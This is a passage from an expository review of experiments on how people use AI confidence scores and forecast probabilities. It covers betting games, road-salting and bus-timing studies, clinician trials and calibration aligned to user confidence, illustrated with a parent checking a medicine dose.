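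For a third group, the AI was right on all five of those questions but reported only 10 to 40% confidence. This reduced bets less than the confident errors did, but it reduced earnings almost as much. After question 15, people who had seen neither problem won 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents after five underconfident answers and 4.0 cents after five confident errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows what happened from question 19, after all the errors were over.

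| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements right, to question 40 | Judgements right, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one confident error reduced trust, but those participants had seen no other answers. In the betting experiment, judgements became more accurate again after five or more errors, but bets hardly recovered. People seem to have relearned what the scores meant without regaining their willingness to bet money on them. This fits the fast learning Li and Steyvers observed, because their participants made judgements without choosing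 how much to risk.

The lasting damage to judgement may be smaller than it appeared in the first comparison. The people in the table who saw five errors were right 86% and then 90% of the time, well above the earlier group's 78%. Their caution was also reasonable, because by question 15 they had typically seen the AI get more answers wrong than right, and they could not know that the bad run was over.

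Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads from one subject to another. They mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on the other type. A few confident mistakes about recipes might therefore make a parent less willing to follow the same chatbot on medicines. This would protect her if the chatbot is equally unreliable on both, but would make her less likely to take good advice if its medical scores are sound.

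These lasting effects weaken the case for exaggerating confidence to make people follow good advice. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the work supporting exaggeration did not study its effects over time. Users who follow an exaggerated score into several errors may later discount scores they should trust.

### When better discrimination is worth more than accuracy

Learning to read a confidence score helps only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier dot experiment, *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measured how much this separation helps. The 110 participants watched dots of four colours for three seconds and chose the most common colour. This time, the question had a correct answer. Participants then saw an AI's choice and confidence score, could change their own choice, and learned the correct answer. Each person did 100 trials with one of five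 AIs.

The theory behind the experiment assumes that a person follows the AI whenever its score means it is more likely to be right than she is. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the person's own accuracy, and d the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, measured on the log-odds scale in standard deviations. Her final accuracy is then:

h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

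r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of a) / d − d / 2

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The last term of the first formula counts the AI's right answers that score high enough for her to accept. The rest covers the cases where she relies on herself and is right with probability h. If discrimination is perfect, the formula reduces to a + (1 − a) × h, because she accepts every right answer and uses her own judgement on the others.

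In the table, the predictions come from putting each group's accuracy before advice into this formula.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | Predicted after advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People who used the AI with 55% accuracy and excellent discrimination ended up right 78% of the time, more often than people who used any of three AIs that were 11 points more accurate but had less informative scores. The first group started at 57%, slightly higher than some of the other groups, but not by enough to explain the difference. The group with no useful scores also started at 57% and reached only 67%.

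The predictions assume that each person is equally sure on every trial and knows what the scores mean. Participants in every group came within 4 points of the predictions, helped by 100 rounds of feedback. A user without that feedback would probably gain less from the same scores.

Designers may not often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between the two across 102 versions of older open language models on a reading comprehension test.

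A score's discrimination, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, has no value to someone who would follow the AI whatever the score. For example, if a parent has no idea of the right dose of a medicine and nobody to ask, her best choice of dose is always the chatbot's, so only the chatbot's accuracy matters. A score that discriminates well becomes useful if she can also call a pharmacist or give no medicine, because she can use it to decide when to do so.

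## Whether people adjust their use of confidence to the stakes

A parent who asks about the mild medicine and then about the dangerous one should treat the same confidence score differently. When the pharmacy is closed, her decision threshold is 33% for the mild medicine and 83% for the dangerous one, so she should follow an answer scored at 75% about the mild medicine but reject one with the same score about the dangerous medicine.

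Higher stakes could change her behaviour in three ways. She could follow advice less often at every score, even 99%. She could check the advice more often. Or she could demand a higher score before acting, so that she still follows advice at 97% but no longer at 75%. Under the threshold formula, the third response is the right one. If she can phone the pharmacist, she should also make more calls, and with the costs used earlier, all the extra calls about the dangerous medicine should come at scores between 50% and 95%.

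An experiment can separate these responses only if it varies both the score and the stakes. Warren and colleagues' participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening answers, but the effect of high confidence did not differ significantly between topics. That looks more like general caution than a higher threshold.

### Saying "I don't know" when mistakes cost money

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to admit that they don't know an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and allowed them to decline any question. They used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time, so following its advice couldn't count as sensible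 reliance on a good source.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 310 new people with prerecorded AI answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 2 (812 people), the researchers explained these payments once. In Study 3 (843 people), they repeated the explanation with every question. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

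| Study and advice | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes | Right, no stakes | Right, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

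Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more questions, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies, and concluded that AI advice and stakes act largely independently. This conclusion depends on measuring the changes in percentage points. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by similar amounts, 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. In relative terms, however, the share rose by just over a quarter without AI and quadrupled with it.

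Even with stakes, people who had AI advice declined no more than 8% of the questions. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but the Study 3 figures imply that they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Stakes raised average confidence from 30 to 38 among people without AI, but hardly changed it among people with AI (76 without stakes and 74 with them). The difference between these two effects was statistically significant.

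These ratings help explain why people kept answering. Under the payment rule, answering a question is worthwhile if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI and stakes were 74% confident on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they got only 17% of the questions right. Their threshold for answering may have been sensible, but their main problem was overconfidence.

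People without AI seem to have set their threshold for answering too low. When there were stakes, they answered 79% of the questions, although their confidence averaged only 38% across all questions. Even if they had reported zero confidence for every question they declined, their average for the ones they answered would have been only about 48%.

Stakes made people more wary of the AI. In Study 3, participants asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when there were stakes, compared with 5.3 when there were none. This is consistent with general caution. Some participants may also have checked the answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this. The AI gave no confidence score, so participants could not respond to the stakes by requiring a higher one.

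The payments also added a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones at the same time, which set the threshold at 50%. Without the payments, a wrong guess cost nothing. A direct test of the formula would keep the reward at 10 cents and raise the penalty from 10 cents to 90, which would move the threshold from 50% to 90%.

### Road salting with a known best policy

Weather researchers have tested people's thresholds more directly, by giving them probabilities and paying them for good decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied decisions about salting icy roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes such an experiment in detail.

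In LeClerc's experiment, 304 people recruited from psychology courses managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000 in game money. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They saw the outcome after each decision, and at the end received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000.

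If p is the chance of freezing, not salting costs p × $6,000 on average, so salting is better when p is above 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. The parent faces the same kind of choice between calling the pharmacist and following the advice without checking it.

All participants saw a temperature forecast. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and another saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A third group received a recommendation on whether to salt, and a fourth saw only the temperature. The table shows how much more their decisions cost on average than the best policy, which cost between $924 and $1,000 per night. It also shows how often they made mistakes when the chance of freezing was close to 17%.

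| Forecast | Extra average cost per night | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when the chance was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |

People who saw percentages or frequencies made better decisions overall than people who saw only the temperature, but their decisions were still far from the best policy. Across the full range of forecasts, they salted on 77% of the nights when they should have and 16% of the nights when they shouldn't have, compared with 70% and 26% for the other two groups combined.

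People who saw percentages seldom salted when the chance of freezing was only just high enough to justify it. This fits the thresholds some participants reported using, which averaged 31% for those shown percentages and 27 in 100 for those shown frequencies, well above the ideal 17%. Only 2 of the 155 people who saw numbers described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty.

Small errors in the threshold cost little, as do small errors in a label's cut-points. Failing to salt when the chance of freezing is 20% adds $200 to the average cost, while failing to salt when it is 40% adds $1,400.

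LeClerc discusses the possibility that people wait too long because they often prefer to gamble when all their options involve losses. Salting means a certain loss of $1,000, while not salting offers a chance of losing nothing. Similarly, a parent might put off a tiresome call, hoping the dose is right. But the experiment didn't compare this explanation with simpler ones, such as participants not knowing how to calculate the threshold.

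### Why good recommendations did not help

The salting recommendations matched the 17% rule exactly, so anyone who always followed them would have had no extra cost. Yet people who received them did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), a summary of three salting experiments, also reports that adding recommendations to probabilities didn't improve decisions.

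People did not follow the recommendation closely enough to benefit from it, even though its cut-point was perfect for the costs. This is a problem for the idea that designers can spare users the calculation by choosing a label's cut-points to suit the costs. People may have held back partly because good advice about a costly risk often looks wrong afterwards. When the chance of freezing is 20%, the system should recommend salting, but four times out of five the roads would have been fine without it. Someone who sees only the recommendation may conclude that it is unreliable, while someone who sees "20%" expects most nights to stay above freezing.

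The results in the table come from 150 participants who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. Those who began with the less accurate set performed similarly with all four formats, so showing probabilities gave them no clear advantage. Seeing the less accurate forecasts first may have made people less willing to use the numbers, as confident errors did in the betting experiments.

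The experiment also kept the costs fixed, so we can't tell whether participants who used a threshold of about 30% had lowered it from 50% because the penalty was so large or would have used 30% whatever the penalty. An earlier salting game by Roulston et al. (2006) used penalties that reflected how many people would need the roads the next morning. LeClerc notes that uncertainty estimates improved decisions in that game too, but players could have made better decisions overall without salting at lower probabilities before busy mornings.

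### Bus departures and displays that suit several thresholds

A bus passenger has to weigh the risk of missing the bus against time spent waiting at the stop. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) gave people incentives to make good decisions about when to catch a bus, and compared ways of showing how uncertain its arrival time was.

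One display was a quantile dotplot, which represents a forecast as a set of equally likely outcomes. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. A passenger who accepts a 5% risk of missing the bus can arrive at the stop just after the time marked by the first dot, and one who accepts a 20% risk can arrive just after the fourth. Both can use the same display, and the designer doesn't need to know how bad missing the bus would be for either of them.

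Fernandes and colleagues found that these dotplots made decisions more consistent. The standard deviation within each person's results was 3 percentage points, 4 points lower than with the control display. Cumulative distribution plots, which show the probability that the bus will have arrived by each time, worked nearly as well. Both graphs led to better decisions than text, and how well the text worked depended on which probability interval it gave.

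Like a label's cut-point, a text message about when a bus will arrive suits only some users. If the bus has a 20% chance of arriving before the time in the message, the message suits someone who accepts a 20% risk of missing the bus, but not someone who accepts only 5%.

### When the cost itself changes

In a 2006 survey of the American public, reported in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, Morss, Lazo and Demuth varied both the probability of damage and the cost of preventing it. The 1,465 respondents imagined managing a reservoir that might flood a town or growing fruit that might freeze. Preventing $100,000 of damage cost $10,000 for some and $20,000 for others, so the best thresholds for paying were 10% and 20%. Each person decided whether to pay at several probabilities.

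Respondents were more likely to pay as the probability rose, but the cost of the precaution made little difference. They also took too few precautions. When the chance of damage was 40%, at least twice the ideal threshold, 37% of those with the reservoir and 25% of those with the fruit still chose not to pay. These figures exclude 232 people who gave the same answer to every forecast, including the ones without percentages.

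The survey could easily have missed people adjusting their threshold to the costs, even though its results suggest that they use a probability without doing so. It used probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Someone applying the formula would refuse to pay at 5% and pay at 40%, whatever the precaution cost. The cheaper precaution breaks even at exactly 10% and the more expensive one at exactly 20%, so two people who faced different costs could both follow the formula and still give identical answers. A forecast of 15% would have separated them.

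Most respondents had thresholds well above the ideal, though, so the survey could still have detected a shift at higher probabilities. For example, if people had waited until the risk was twice the ideal threshold, many more would have paid at 20% when the precaution was cheap. The lack of any clear difference is therefore some evidence against adjustment, but it is weak because no real money was involved and each person saw only one cost. A parent who asks about two medicines on the same evening, by contrast, can compare the dangers directly.

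The same survey asked some people at what chance of rain they would move a picnic indoors, and others at what chance of frost they would cover garden plants that would otherwise die. The average threshold was higher for the picnic. People may have thought that losing the plants was worse, or that covering them was less trouble, and either would justify the difference. But the two groups may also have differed from each other, or people may interpret rain and frost forecasts differently. Morss and colleagues leave the reason open.

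### Clinicians' responses to confidence

Using medical decisions, which have serious consequences in real life, isn't enough to make an experiment a test of whether people adjust to the stakes. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's suggestions, and then with its probabilities as well. The AI was right about 81% of the time. The researchers counted confidence below 90% as low.

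Clinicians agreed less with suggestions that had low confidence scores than with suggestions that had no score, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. They also took longer over the low-confidence images. They may have been checking the AI's suggestions more carefully, but these images were probably harder to diagnose. The scores appeared only in later stages of the experiment, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

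High confidence didn't significantly increase trust, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase. The paper also reports that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.02), while a drop of 8.7 points with low confidence was not significant (p = 0.675). These figures are hard to reconcile, because the second estimate would have to be more than 30 times as uncertain as the first. If the two estimates were accidentally swapped, their uncertainties would be almost equal. High confidence may therefore have reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, which would be a serious loss.

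Dermatologists in another experiment seldom changed their minds after seeing an AI's advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

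When dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases. Average accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point, from 63%.

The 10% figure partly reflects the scoring. The researchers counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, whichever way the dermatologist was leaning. If a dermatologist first rated a malignant lesion at 30 and the AI rated it at 80, the dermatologist had to move to at least 61, more than 60% of the way towards the AI's rating, to count as adopting its advice. A large change, such as from 30 to 55, would still have counted as a wrong answer.

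The displayed confidence was also of little use because the researchers set it at random, between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, whether or not the AI was right. Dermatologists had no reason to trust a rating of 85 more than one of 75, so their reluctance to follow the AI doesn't show how they would respond to an informative score.

Neither medical study varied the stakes, so neither can show whether clinicians adjust to how harmful an error would be. Their published averages also combine two kinds of advice that call for different thresholds, as in the heart disease simulation. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a dermatologist should switch from "benign" to "malignant" when the AI has more than about a 9% chance of being right, but from "malignant" to "benign" only when that chance is above about 91%. Rejecting the AI's advice could therefore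 be dangerous in the first case but sensible in the second.

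## What a score adds to what the user already knows

A confidence score normally doesn't account for what the user already knows. The dermatologists who overruled an AI had examined the lesions themselves, and a parent who asks about a dose may remember what she gave last time. Even a perfectly calibrated score can therefore lead a user to the wrong decision.

### A calibrated score that misleads

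Suppose a chatbot gives only two scores, 60% and 80%, equally often. Half of the parents who see each score already feel confident that the recommended dose is right, and half are unsure. The table shows how often the dose is right.

| Chatbot's score | Parent confident in the dose | Parent unsure | All parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

The 60% and 80% scores are both perfectly calibrated. The parents' own confidence is also informative, because the dose is right for 85% of the confident parents and 55% of the unsure ones. Yet when a parent is confident, a dose scored at 60% is more likely to be right than one scored at 80%.

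This could happen if the chatbot and the parent have different information. The chatbot might report 60% because a medicine comes in two strengths and it hasn't been told which bottle the parent has. She can see the bottle, so she can resolve most of the doubt herself. The chatbot might report 80% when the official dose has recently changed and it sometimes repeats the old one. When it does, parents who remember the old dose feel confident in the wrong advice.

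With the dangerous medicine and no pharmacist to call, the decision threshold is 83%. Confident parents should follow the dose when the score is 60% and reject it when the score is 80%, while unsure parents should do the opposite. Under the earlier costs, the average loss is then 10 points. A parent who applies the threshold to the score alone rejects every dose and loses 14 points on average. If she also uses her own confidence, but never trusts a higher score less than a lower one, her lowest possible average loss is 12.5 points, which she gets by rejecting only the 60% doses she is unsure about. For the mild medicine, whose threshold is 33%, this rule is the best possible, so the reversal does no harm.

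*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines a user as rational if greater confidence, either the AI's or her own, never makes her less willing to act. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, there are infinitely many possible situations in which no user who is rational in this sense can make the best decisions, even though the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative. This can happen even if the score is the best estimate anyone could make from the information the AI has.

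The theorem doesn't show how common these situations are. "Rational" also has a narrow meaning here, since a parent who knew the figures in the table would be sensible to trust the 60% score more. But to learn those figures, she would need a long record of answers, sorted by how confident she had felt.

### The alignment condition

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition called human-alignment that rules out this problem. The chance that the advice is right must not fall when the AI's confidence, the user's confidence or both rise. The example violates this condition by 20 percentage points, because a confident parent's chance of having the right dose falls from 95% to 75% as the score rises from 60% to 80%.

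If there are no violations, some rule that trusts higher confidence more is the best possible rule, and if the violations are small, the best such rule is at most slightly worse than the best possible one. This guarantee is loose. In the dangerous medicine example, it limits the loss from a 20-point violation to 34 points per decision, but the actual loss is 2.5 points.

A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of user confidence. This is a form of multicalibration, which researchers first developed to make algorithms fairer. The chatbot would ask the parent how sure she is before showing its score. A confident parent would see 95% instead of 60%, and 75% instead of 80%. An unsure parent would see 25% instead of 60%, and 85% instead of 80%. Either parent could apply the 83% threshold directly and reach the lowest average loss of 10. But she would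 have to know that the score already includes her confidence, because if she lowered an 85% score when she felt unsure, she would count her doubt twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for violations in existing data from 471 Americans who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, people's incomes and photos of cities with an AI's help. Participants became more confident as the AI's confidence rose, whatever their initial confidence, which fits the assumption that people trust higher scores more. The city photo task had only one violation and was the only task in which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone.

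The other tasks fit the theory less well. Judgements about income had the largest violation, at 30 points, but people with advice had almost the same AUROC as the AI alone (0.799 against 0.800). For paintings, the largest violation was only 6 points, yet people with advice had an AUROC of 0.820, against 0.867 for the AI alone. Something other than misalignment must have limited people's performance on the paintings. The researchers advise caution because they compared different tasks and did not vary the alignment within any one task.

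### Testing alignment with a card game

In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game, 302 of whom only supplied data for recalibrating the AI. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The game then drew a card from the pile, and participants guessed its colour and rated their confidence. They were then shown the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. They gained a point, worth 12 pence, for each correct final guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

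The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design. For each probability it reported, one pile had a higher share of red cards and another had a share lower by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, they biased the cards towards the AI's probability, so if a pile had a higher share of red cards than the AI reported, participants tended to see too many black ones. A second group saw cards biased the other way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth saw the same cards as the least aligned group, but with recalibrated AI probabilities.

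| Cards shown | AI's probabilities | Largest alignment violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's probability | Original | 20 points |
| Biased towards the AI's probability | Recalibrated | 12 points |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | Original | 10 points |
| Unbiased | Original | 6 points |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted how often participants' final guess was the more common colour in the pile. Among participants who first guessed the less common colour, the two groups with better alignment and original probabilities corrected themselves at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group.

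That gap probably overstates the value of alignment, because the bias in the cards also changed how useful the AI was. Suppose a pile is 55% red and the AI reports 46%. In the least aligned group, the cards would tend to look too black, so both the cards and the AI's estimate would point the participant to the wrong colour. When the bias went the other way, black-heavy cards from a mostly red pile usually came with an AI estimate that strongly favoured red, so the AI was better able to correct people's mistakes. The theorem can't explain much of the gap either, because the best rule that trusts higher confidence more would have done almost equally well in every group.

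Recalibration gives a fairer test because both groups saw the same cards. The researchers calculated new probabilities for each of four levels of participant confidence. This reduced the average violation by about two thirds and hardly changed the overall calibration error, which was already low. Participants chose the more common colour about 2 points more often, whether or not they had first guessed it. The evidence was strong for people whose first guess had been the better one, but for the others the odds that recalibration had helped were only about 2.6 to 1.

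Two points is a small gain for a method that requires asking every user how confident she is. The gain might be larger with more calibration data, as the researchers suggest, or for users who have time to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes the best decision rule quicker to learn. That could matter to a parent, who gets far less feedback on her decisions than participants in these experiments did.

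### Following whoever seems surer

When people disagree with an AI, they tend to go with whichever seems more confident. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes this pattern from earlier work and tests how it depends on the AI's accuracy. In the study, 135 people each classified 192 blurred images into 16 categories, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some saw only the AI's top choice, while others saw its confidence in every category, shown as shades of green.

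The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less often they switched. Showing the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate of three AIs and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. The least accurate AI was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence may have misled people. The green shades used to show confidence also revealed the AI's second and third choices, which may have tempted people to switch to them.

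People's confidence in their own predictions about share prices strongly affected whether they accepted an AI's. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people in Britain used a summary of a company's earnings call to predict whether its shares would rise. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its prediction 42% of the time if they had been unsure of their own and 23% if they had been confident.

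The researchers also told participants that the AI was right either 51% or 80% of the time. Confident people accepted its advice in 16% of disagreements when told 51% and in 30% when told 80%. Unsure people accepted it in 40% and 45%, which was not a significant difference, so they deferred to an AI described as little better than chance almost as often as to one described as 80% accurate. The paper's claim that shaping self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50% is an upper bound, because it comes from comparing confident and unsure decisions and the researchers did not try to change anyone's confidence.

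Choosing the more confident answer works well only if the user's confidence and the AI's are both accurate. Suppose a parent is choosing between two doses and feels 90% sure of one, but is right only 70% of the time when she feels that sure. The chatbot recommends the other dose with a well-calibrated score of 80%. If she keeps her own answer because 90% is higher, she will be right only about 37% of the time, assuming she and the chatbot make mistakes independently.

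### Calibrating the user

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's self-confidence instead of the AI's. They used Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction task. In their first study, of 94 people, those whose self-confidence was less well calibrated had higher rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI.

A second study compared three ways of correcting people's self-confidence, without any AI advice. Some of the 241 participants had to explain why their answer might be wrong, some bet coins on it, and some first did 20 practice predictions with feedback on both accuracy and confidence. Explaining and feedback both improved calibration, but betting didn't. Participants found explaining mentally demanding. Those who received no help had the least accurate confidence, but they rated it as more appropriate than the explanation and feedback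 groups rated theirs.

The third study gave 57 people the feedback session and then AI advice with confidence scores, while 60 others got the advice without the session. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received feedback were more likely than the others to follow whichever side was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often and got more final answers right, but they did not follow wrong advice any less often.

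Much of this improvement may have come from practice. The feedback group had seen the right answers to 20 extra cases, and its members were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, while the AI was right 75% of the time. Advice did not significantly raise their accuracy, and they were not significantly better than the other group at choosing the right side in a disagreement.

Better-calibrated self-confidence also made the AI's misleading scores more harmful. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, people who had received feedback made more errors than those who hadn't, because they had learned to take confidence seriously. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend making sure the AI is well calibrated before training users.

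People's self-confidence also drifts towards the AI's, and according to Li and colleagues, whether this helps depends on the person's initial confidence. Suppose a parent feels 75% sure about doses but is right 60% of the time. A chatbot that usually reports 65% would bring her confidence closer to her accuracy, while one that usually reports 90% would make her more overconfident. This drift could undermine scores that a designer has adjusted to users' confidence, because a user who says she is "fairly sure" may mean something different after a few months of using the chatbot.

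### When more evidence would change the decision

The parent may also be able to get information that neither she nor the chatbot has yet. How much this new information could change a probability depends partly on evidence strength, the amount of information the probability is already based on. A treatment that worked for 7 of 10 patients and one that worked for 4,900 of 7,000 both have an estimated success rate of 70%, but three more failures for each would lower the first estimate to 54% and leave the second at about 70%.

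If the patient needs a decision now, the same threshold applies to both treatments. Suppose giving a treatment that fails loses 40 points and withholding one that would work loses 20. The threshold is then 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%, so the doctor should use either treatment today if its chance of working is higher than that. The difference between the treatments matters if the doctor can wait for more results.

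Suppose three more patients' results will arrive next week. For the treatment with 10 patients on record, the new estimate would be 54% with no successes, 62% with one, 69% with two and 77% with three. The doctor should change her mind if there are no successes or only one. If each estimate is the share of successes so far, the chance of that is about 24%, and waiting for the results reduces the average loss by about 0.9 points. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself causes a smaller loss than that. For the treatment with 7,000 patients on record, three results can't move the estimate below 67%, so waiting for them has no benefit.

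Showing the number of past cases beside the score would reveal this difference, but not how much other kinds of information could help. If the treatment works for almost everyone with a certain gene and almost nobody without it, a blood test for that gene would be valuable even after 7,000 cases. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows the right dose can settle the parent's question however much data the chatbot has.

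### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

Researchers distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits to what a model has learned. Two people of the same age and health can have very different medical bills because one of them breaks a leg. Training a model on more records of similar people won't help it predict the accident. But if its training data included few people like them, more records could improve its predictions of their bills.

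*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty from noise in the data and uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge. In the experiment, 240 participants predicted health-insurance costs with help from an AI. They relied on the AI less when it described either kind of uncertainty than when it expressed none, and describing noise in the data reduced their reliance more. Both descriptions slightly raised satisfaction and made the system seem more useful.

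If nobody can get more information and the two kinds of uncertainty are equally large, their source shouldn't affect how much a person relies on the prediction. If more information is available, a gap in the model's knowledge is usually a better reason to hold off than noise is, because someone else may be able to fill the gap. The participants instead relied less on the prediction when the uncertainty came from noise. That was reasonable if they assumed that noise made the prediction less accurate than a gap did, as they may have. Even so, a parent who reads that a chatbot "has little information about this medicine" may not take that as a reason to call someone who has more.

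### Whether indicators prompt people to look things up

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* measured whether people looked for outside information when they saw an AI's uncertainty at different levels of detail. The 192 participants were screened to have a degree and not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and saw a fixed answer from GPT-4o mini to each one. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a percentage for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

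| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| For each reasoning step | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| For each word | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

The single percentage, which is closest to an ordinary confidence score, did not significantly change how often people searched or opened links, though one participant described having to "really dig" when the figure was around 50%. It did slightly lower people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale.

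People who saw a percentage for each reasoning step checked less, but it is unclear how much less they used links because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that this group opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Elsewhere it gives the group's figures as 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average 32%.

The search figures make the result look less worrying. People who saw a percentage for each step searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People without uncertainty information searched on 34% overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The percentages therefore seem to have reduced searching mainly where it was unnecessary, which could explain why accuracy hardly changed. But they didn't help people reject the AI's wrong answers, since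 both groups agreed with about 52% of them.

The groups also differed in more than the level of detail. The percentages for each step appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, so participants had more to read as well as more scores. One participant said there was no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information". A diagram without percentages might have reduced searching just as much.

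Searching also improved accuracy less than it might with easier questions. One participant said they had carefully checked the answers online and felt very confident, but got only half of them right. A parent with a hard medical question is more likely to get the right answer by calling a pharmacist than by using a search engine.
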